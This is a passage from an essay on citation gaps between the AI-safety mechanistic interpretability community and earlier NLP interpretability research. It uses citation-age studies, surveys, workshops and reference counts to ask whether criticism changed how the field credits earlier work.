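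But renaming doesn't explain two of the clearest citation gaps. Arora and colleagues had written about "superposition" and "polysemy", and sparse coding kept its name when safety researchers took it up. In both cases, a search for the safety community's own terms could have found the older papers. Either nobody ran that search or nobody recognised the results as relevant.

### Authors who saw a different question

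Some authors knew the earlier work. Causal scrubbing is the best example. One of its developers said they had read the papers by Geiger's group beforehand and considered their own method importantly different. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues said how their work differed from research on disentanglement but cited none of that research.

A real difference from earlier work can justify discussing that work only briefly, but it doesn't justify leaving out the citation, since authors usually show that a method is new by citing the nearest old one and explaining the contrast. Turner and colleagues did this with steering vectors, and Elhage and colleagues did it with earlier studies of attention heads. This explanation therefore fits some of the best-referenced papers but accounts for only a few of the missing citations. The causal scrubbing authors attributed their omission to forgetfulness rather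 than to the difference.

Most of the evidence here also comes from what authors said after someone had complained. Only they know what they had read, but they have an interest in the answer. Casper, who had no such interest, also believed that the circuits researchers knew about disentanglement when they wrote *Zoom In*.

Researchers can also believe their work is different before they compare it with anyone else's. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Nanda's guide as saying that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the rest of the field because of its culture and "research taste". He may be right, but a researcher who already expects other interpretability work to address different questions has less reason to check whether a particular paper answers hers.

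### How unusual are the gaps?

NLP researchers also mostly cite recent work. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) analysed about 71,500 papers from the ACL archive. About 62% of the works these papers cite had come out in the previous five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of citations to works at least ten years old reached about 30% in 2014 and fell to 17.5% in 2021.

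Most of the papers that safety researchers left out were of an age that NLP authors cite fairly rarely.

| Work left out | Missing from | Age at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues on word senses, 2016 | *Toy Models*, first version, 2022 | 6 years |
| Neural cache, 2016 | Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | 6 years |
| SPINE, 2017 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | 6 years |
| Neural Turing Machine, 2014 | Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | 8 years |
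| Faruqui and colleagues on sparse word vectors, 2015 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | 8 years |
| Hinton and colleagues on distributed representations, 1986 | *Toy Models*, 2022 | 36 years |

By Singh and colleagues' figures, only about 21% of the citations in NLP papers go to works between five and ten years old. This makes the gaps less surprising but can't show that they are normal, because the figures cover only papers that were cited, and the accusation is about relevant papers that should have been. Singh and colleagues say that nobody can measure these omissions directly, because it takes an expert to judge which old papers are relevant and good.

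Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, objected that NLP is not unusual in the age of the works it cites. They compared the average age of cited works across 15 fields, using about 300,000 preprints.

| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | 10.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
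| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

The age of cited papers fell in all four AI fields, while in many of the other fields it stayed level or rose. Nguyen and Eger concluded that it fell because the AI fields move fast and new results soon make old ones obsolete.

Growth alone can make a field's citations much more recent. If a field has published the same number of papers every year for 20 years and authors choose what to cite at random, the cited papers will be 10.5 years old on average. If the field's output instead grows by half every year, most of the papers are recent, and the average drops to about 3 years, even though authors are just as willing to read old work. The number of NLP papers in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold in nine years, which is close to that rate.

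In their 2024 study, Wahle and colleagues replied that the decline remains after adjusting for the number of papers. Their larger sample covers 1980 to 2023, and NLP had the lowest average citation age of any field they compared, 9.44 years, although medicine was practically level at 9.47. To adjust for growth, they divided a field's citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers *V* it published that year:

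adjusted age = citation age / log(*V* + 1)

Wahle and colleagues' formula doesn't seem to correct for growth as they intended. A correction for growth should make the fall in citation age look smaller, but if citation age falls from 10 to 9 years while output doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 papers, the raw figure drops by 10% and the adjusted one by 18%. They report a smaller adjusted decline for NLP, 10.4% instead of 12.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the formula as printed. Their better evidence is that the number of NLP papers and the average citation age were only weakly correlated from year to year. Nguyen and Eger's point about obsolete results would hold even if the correction for volume were perfect.

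Who is right about the cause matters less for the accusations against safety researchers. Both sides find that papers in NLP and machine learning cite comparatively recent work, and Nguyen and Eger find the same in computer vision, where the Circuits researchers started. Neither study measured the safety community's papers separately, so we don't know whether those papers cite older work less than other AI papers do.

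NLP researchers have also grown less likely to cite other disciplines. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, measured how evenly a field's citations are spread over 23 fields:

diversity = 1 − Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *p*<sub>*f*</sub><sup>2</sup>

Here *p*<sub>*f*</sub> is the share of citations that go to field *f*. The score is 0.5 if half go to computer science and half to linguistics, and 0.32 if the split is 80 to 20. Between 1980 and 2020, the score for the works that NLP papers cite fell by 0.18, while the average for all fields rose by 0.08. The paper's summary reports a larger fall, from 0.58 to 0.31, which closely matches the paper's figures for the citations that NLP receives.

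By 2020, 83% of NLP's citations went to computer science, up from about 54% in 1990. The share going to other NLP papers also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, but only to the average for all fields. NLP academics who accuse the newer community of insularity therefore belong to a field with a similar problem. Any particular accusation may still be right, but the similarity suggests that missing citations aren't peculiar to safety research.

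### Did NLP researchers overlook the safety community?

The older interpretability work was not obscure in its own field, which makes it harder to excuse outsiders for missing it. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, traced citations among 185,384 papers, starting from those at two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023. They counted as interpretability any work that aims to deepen understanding of models' behavior or inner workings. Most citations to this work came from papers on other topics. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than one on machine translation.

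Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, most of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said interpretability research had given them ideas for their own. The survey is weaker evidence than the citations, because they recruited partly through their own networks and probably reached people who already liked the subject. Both results are about NLP, and together they suggest that anyone who followed NLP would have come across interpretability research, while someone who read mainly safety forums might not have.

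Each community may have overlooked the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many NLP interpretability researchers did not know another community was growing outside the usual venues, and that safety researchers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. This is what one would expect if separate venues explain the missing citations, but the evidence is again testimony, without a count to support it.

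Under academic rules, it is worse to overlook refereed work than unpublished work. ACL expects authors to cite all relevant refereed publications but may excuse them for not knowing about unpublished work, particularly if it is recent or few people have cited it. Under this standard, leaving out Arora's journal article is a fault, while an NLP researcher who had never seen the Conjecture post could be excused. ACL still requires authors to credit any work that influenced them, wherever it appeared. Reviewers can be stricter than the rules. One researcher told Pranav and colleagues that reviewers expect authors to comment on every new preprint.

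Forum posts sometimes reach academic reference lists. The logit lens, a way to read off what a model would predict at each layer, first appeared in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it alongside academic papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list safety papers that missed NLP research, but no critic has compiled a list of NLP papers that missed safety research. A critic could start by checking how many NLP papers on copying or attention heads from 2022 onwards cite the work on induction heads.

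## How citation practice changed

Evidence of a change in citation practice has to come from what researchers published, because they can promise to read more widely without doing it. Reference lists are the most direct evidence, but comments, digests and surveys also show whom researchers credit and where they think their field began.

### One reference list

Four of the 51 references in the 2022 paper on induction heads are earlier NLP interpretability papers, if that means papers that appeared before 2021 and whose main purpose is to examine what an NLP model has learned or how it works. All four are from 2019 and are about attention. Jesse Vig wrote one on displaying attention patterns, and teams led by Elena Voita, Kevin Clark and Phu Mon Htut wrote the others, on what attention heads do. These papers make up 8% of the list, or 10% if a 2017 software tool by Llion Jones for visualising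 attention is also counted.

Olsson and colleagues name these four works together as examples and refer readers to the team's 2021 paper for discussion. They also cite four papers on how a network's error varies with its weights, although they call their own thoughts on that connection superficial.

The cut-off date excludes the NLP work that Olsson and colleagues discuss most closely, a 2021 paper by Joe O'Connor and Jacob Andreas that tested which properties of earlier text help a transformer predict the next word. The paper found that word order matters, which supports the account of induction heads. It also found that removing everything except nouns can improve predictions. This seems to conflict with the account, and Olsson and colleagues explain why they don't find it decisive.

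The team had also consulted NLP academics before publication. In their acknowledgements they thank two for detailed correspondence: Sam Bowman, who co-wrote Htut's paper, and Percy Liang, who devised control tasks for probes with John Hewitt. The paper still didn't cite the neural cache or the other copy models, though the contents of the correspondence are not public.

Counting references also gives a review of a whole literature the same weight as any other paper. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that probing was probably the largest strand of research on BERT and that they couldn't do that work justice, so they referred readers to a review by Anna Rogers and colleagues.

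One list can't show a trend. That would take the same count for each main paper in the series up to 2026.

### Comments and digests

Distill, the journal that published the Circuits thread, had experimented with printing other researchers' comments alongside its articles, and Anthropic's team adopted the idea. For the 2022 paper on induction heads, the team invited comments from outside researchers studying the same subject, including Adam Scherlis and Tom Lieberum. Both replicated parts of the work, but neither mentioned earlier research on copying. Researchers working on the same question at the same time are good at checking a result, but they have often read the same papers as the team that produced it. Readers of *Toy Models of Superposition* did more to improve its account of earlier work by supplying missing references.

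In February 2023, Olah added a summary of follow-up research to the 2021 paper. He described, for example, evidence from Black and colleagues that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, and a larger circuit of attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found. Because the summary covers work that came after the paper, it does not fill any gaps in the paper's citations of earlier work.

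Three months later, Anthropic collected recent comments on four of its papers in a digest, because early readers might never see later comments. In the same update, which has a section on research by other groups, Anthropic singled out an exchange about a model trained to play the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues had used probes to show that the model represents the board's state. Their evidence seemed to contradict the view that networks represent features as directions, but Neel Nanda's follow-up supported that view.

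This section made outside work more visible, but most of that work was recent. For activation patching, it twice refers readers to Meng and colleagues, whose paper Nanda had wrongly credited with the technique.

### Surveys by authors from both communities

Joint surveys are the clearest new practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has almost thirty authors. They include Stephen Casper, the safety community's most detailed critic; Nanda; Atticus Geiger, whose work the causal scrubbing team had forgotten to cite; and Mor Geva, an NLP academic at Tel Aviv University.

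These people may not agree about the past, even though they co-wrote the survey. Apollo Research, where Lee Sharkey then worked, combined their views for the funder Schmidt Sciences, and the survey includes a warning that it may not reflect any individual author's views.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the history of interpretability into three threads. Researchers in the first built models that are easy to interpret, and those in the second asked why a model made a particular decision. Those in the third, which the survey calls mechanistic interpretability, asked how a model solves a general class of problems. Its early examples are studies of image networks, and the NLP research of 2016 to 2019 does not appear in this history.

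Sharkey and colleagues do cite earlier work in their technical sections. They cite a 1981 paper by Hinton for the idea that representations need not line up with single neurons, as well as a 2019 NLP study of neurons, Yun and colleagues' work on BERT, and criticisms from 2019 and 2020 of attention as an explanation. A subsection on probes discusses the difference between finding a correlation and finding a cause, which NLP researchers had worked on years earlier. The field therefore uses these older lessons, even where its official history omits the researchers who learned them.

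*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much longer history. It begins with Hinton's and Elman's networks, and mentions Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's earlier work, from 1969, on what simple networks can and cannot compute. It then covers probing, research on BERT and the debate about whether attention explains a model's decisions. It also compares recent work on circuits with 1990s studies that extracted finite automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) from recurrent networks.

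By the counting rule above, the history by Barez and colleagues cites 16 earlier works of NLP interpretability, excluding borderline cases, while the one by Sharkey and colleagues cites none. The comparison is a little unfair, because Barez and colleagues devote more space to history and Sharkey and colleagues set out to write about the future. Naomi Saphra also co-wrote the newer survey, so its fuller history may be due to a critic joining the project rather than anyone changing their mind.

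Barez and colleagues introduced another useful practice. In their overview of methods, they print citations of formally published work in orange and citations of work without peer review in green. This lets them include work that hasn't been peer reviewed while showing readers how much of a topic rests on it.

Even in this history, Barez and colleagues leave out some earlier language work. They write that sparse autoencoders build on decades of sparse coding, and cite Olshausen and Field and three later works, but that passage omits the sparse word vectors of Faruqui and of SPINE, and Yun's dictionary for BERT. The Conjecture team had left the same gap between neuroscience and language models in 2022.

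### Histories that still begin late

Other recent authors repeat the older version of events. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the dispute between the communities and the charge of "rediscovering", but it still starts the history of mechanistic interpretability with image networks and says that an NLP interpretability community formed as a result of the rise of transformers. That order is wrong, because many of the academics had started with LSTMs around 2016, before transformers existed. The paper does acknowledge that probing is much older than the mechanistic label now attached to it.

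Their own literature search shows one way such errors persist. They found 23 publications from 2024 in the Web of Science database that matched "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They note that the narrower search misses relevant authors who don't use the label, and that the database doesn't index the blogs and forums where much of the newer work appeared. A newcomer who searches for the label would therefore miss much of both literatures.

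Defining the field broadly does not by itself lead authors to credit the work that the definition includes. In a footnote, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes earlier and parallel NLP research in its definition of the field. But when the main text introduces superposition, it cites Elhage and colleagues, not Arora's paper on word senses.

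Williams and colleagues also add philosophers to the possible precursors. They write that philosophers have discussed which parts of a neural network carry its representations since at least 1993, and that these discussions in many ways anticipated the current debate about features as directions.

### An old theory with a new use

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) show that researchers can find useful ideas in older work as well as credit it. They credit the idea that networks represent features as directions to Mikolov's, Arora's and Olah's teams. They then ask how a network could represent relations between features, a problem Smolensky had studied in 1990, and return to proposals from several decades and disciplines.

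Adding vectors loses order. A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would both be "duck + capybara". In 2008 the NLP researchers Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata described a family of models that can avoid this by multiplying each vector by a different matrix before adding:

*r* = *Ax* + *By*

A small example shows how it works. Let duck be (1, 0, 0, 0) and capybara (0, 1, 0, 0), and let *x* be the animal on top. Matrix *A* leaves a vector unchanged, and matrix *B* swaps its first two entries with its last two. Then

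duck on capybara = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

capybara on duck = (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The two scenes now have different vectors, but "duck" has two directions, one for each position. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. If a network works this way, a sparse autoencoder trained on pairs will find every concept twice, and one trained on lists of three will find each one three times. A researcher who doesn't know about the matrices may mistake the echoes for separate concepts.

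Echoes could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes not the best one for steering. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current word. A probe for toxic language, trained only on the last word of each prompt, might learn the direction for "the previous word was toxic". Subtracting that direction would not change the direction for "this word is toxic", which may matter more for what the model writes next.

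Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as speculation and don't test it on a trained language model. But they drew a specific prediction about a new method from the old theory, rather than only citing it as related work. When they extend the scheme to tree structures, they also say that they haven't found the method in the literature, and they name the closest prior work, a type of network that NLP researchers used before transformers.

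### Where the communities meet

In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas presented their paper at a mechanistic interpretability workshop in Vienna, held at the machine learning conference ICML. The workshop gave the newer community an academic workshop of its own, a few months after the BlackboxNLP panel where Nanda conceded that the community had neglected specialised NLP venues. A workshop at ICML exposes the work to academic reviewers, but it also gives researchers less reason to attend BlackboxNLP, where they were already rare according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

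ICML hosted another such workshop in 2026. That year, a reader on a safety forum asked whether people really used "mechanistic interpretability" for work such as linear probes, and another said yes and linked to the workshop's posters. In the same discussion, someone wished that everyone entering the field would read Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper. These comments are anecdotal, but they suggest that the label distinguishes the groups much less than it once did, and that some people in the safety community now recommend the criticism to newcomers.

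AxBench in 2025 and the 2026 comparison on a Llama model tested sparse autoencoders and older, simpler methods on the same tasks. A team that reports its score on such a benchmark can hardly avoid mentioning the older methods, because they appear in the same table and often score higher.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) provides the best quantitative evidence of mixing. It reviews 337 articles on the syntactic knowledge of transformer language models and classes 140 of them as mechanistic. Even in those 140, the two most common approaches were behavioural tests, which use only a model's output, and probing. Both were standard in NLP before the safety community turned to language.

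Part of this result comes from how the reviewers classified the papers. They counted a study as mechanistic if it investigated a model's internal workings, even if it also used probes or behavioural tests. If a team trained probes on every layer and then altered one neuron, its paper would count as mechanistic and add to that group's number of probing papers. The reviewers also chose the label themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how the authors saw themselves or whom they cited.

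The review contains a good example of an old question meeting newer methods. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà looked for the mechanism a small Gemma model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, a problem Linzen and colleagues had studied in LSTMs in 2016. When they changed the activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of the English ones, the model's choice between singular and plural verbs flipped. Such experiments remain uncommon. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies intervene on a model.

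They also report that the number of probing studies on models like BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov published an influential criticism of probing. They suggest that researchers had become more aware of the method's limits. However, interest was also moving from BERT to models that generate text, which may explain some of the fall.

Graichen and colleagues classified the mechanistic studies largely by the taxonomy of Bereska and Gavves, whose review comes from the safety side. The taxonomy distinguishes, for example, studies that only observe a model from those that also intervene on it. NLP researchers are therefore using the newer community's categories. But Graichen and colleagues excluded blog posts because, they argued, the findings often also appear in refereed work, so their review omits safety research that exists only on a forum, however relevant.

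### Did the criticism cause the change?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the clash "ultimately spurred a productive dialogue" and led both communities to re-evaluate and combine their methods. They offer no evidence that the clash caused these changes, and the dates rule out some causal connections.

| Change | Date | Link to the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Outside comments printed with Anthropic's papers | By 2022 | None likely, since the idea came from Distill |
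| References added to *Toy Models* | After September 2022 | Direct, since readers named the missing work |
| Digest of comments and outside research | May 2023 | Possible, three months after Casper's post |
| Survey by Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | Partial, since Casper co-wrote it and it cites Saphra and Wiegreffe |
| Survey by Barez and colleagues | 2026 | Partial, since Saphra co-wrote it |

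The case that criticism changed citation practice is strongest where readers pointed to particular papers, as they did with *Toy Models*. General complaints about insularity had less visible effects. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the observation that people use "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, then define the term by its subject matter instead of by who does the work. This responds to the critics, though it concerns the field's name more than its debt to earlier work.

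Peer review may also have improved citations, especially after the newer community began submitting to conferences and ACL dropped its limits on preprints. It can't account for the changes at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, because the team made them on its own website. For conference papers, one could test this by comparing the first public draft with the published version and checking whether reviewers asked for the references added in between. No critic has made this comparison, and the surveys don't include it.

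The remaining possible explanation is the growth of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the main papers at ACL and four other leading AI conferences. The total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords until 2022, less than 4% of that year's total. In 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19%.

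Given those figures, NLP and machine learning researchers would probably have mixed to some extent even without the critics. Almost a fifth of the papers at these conferences are about language models, so authors and reviewers from the two fields meet constantly, and many newcomers have no history in either. However, Khanbayov and Kurban did not study interpretability or citations, and growth can also draw attention away from older research. A newcomer trying to keep up with thousands of new papers a year has less time for a 2015 paper on word vectors.
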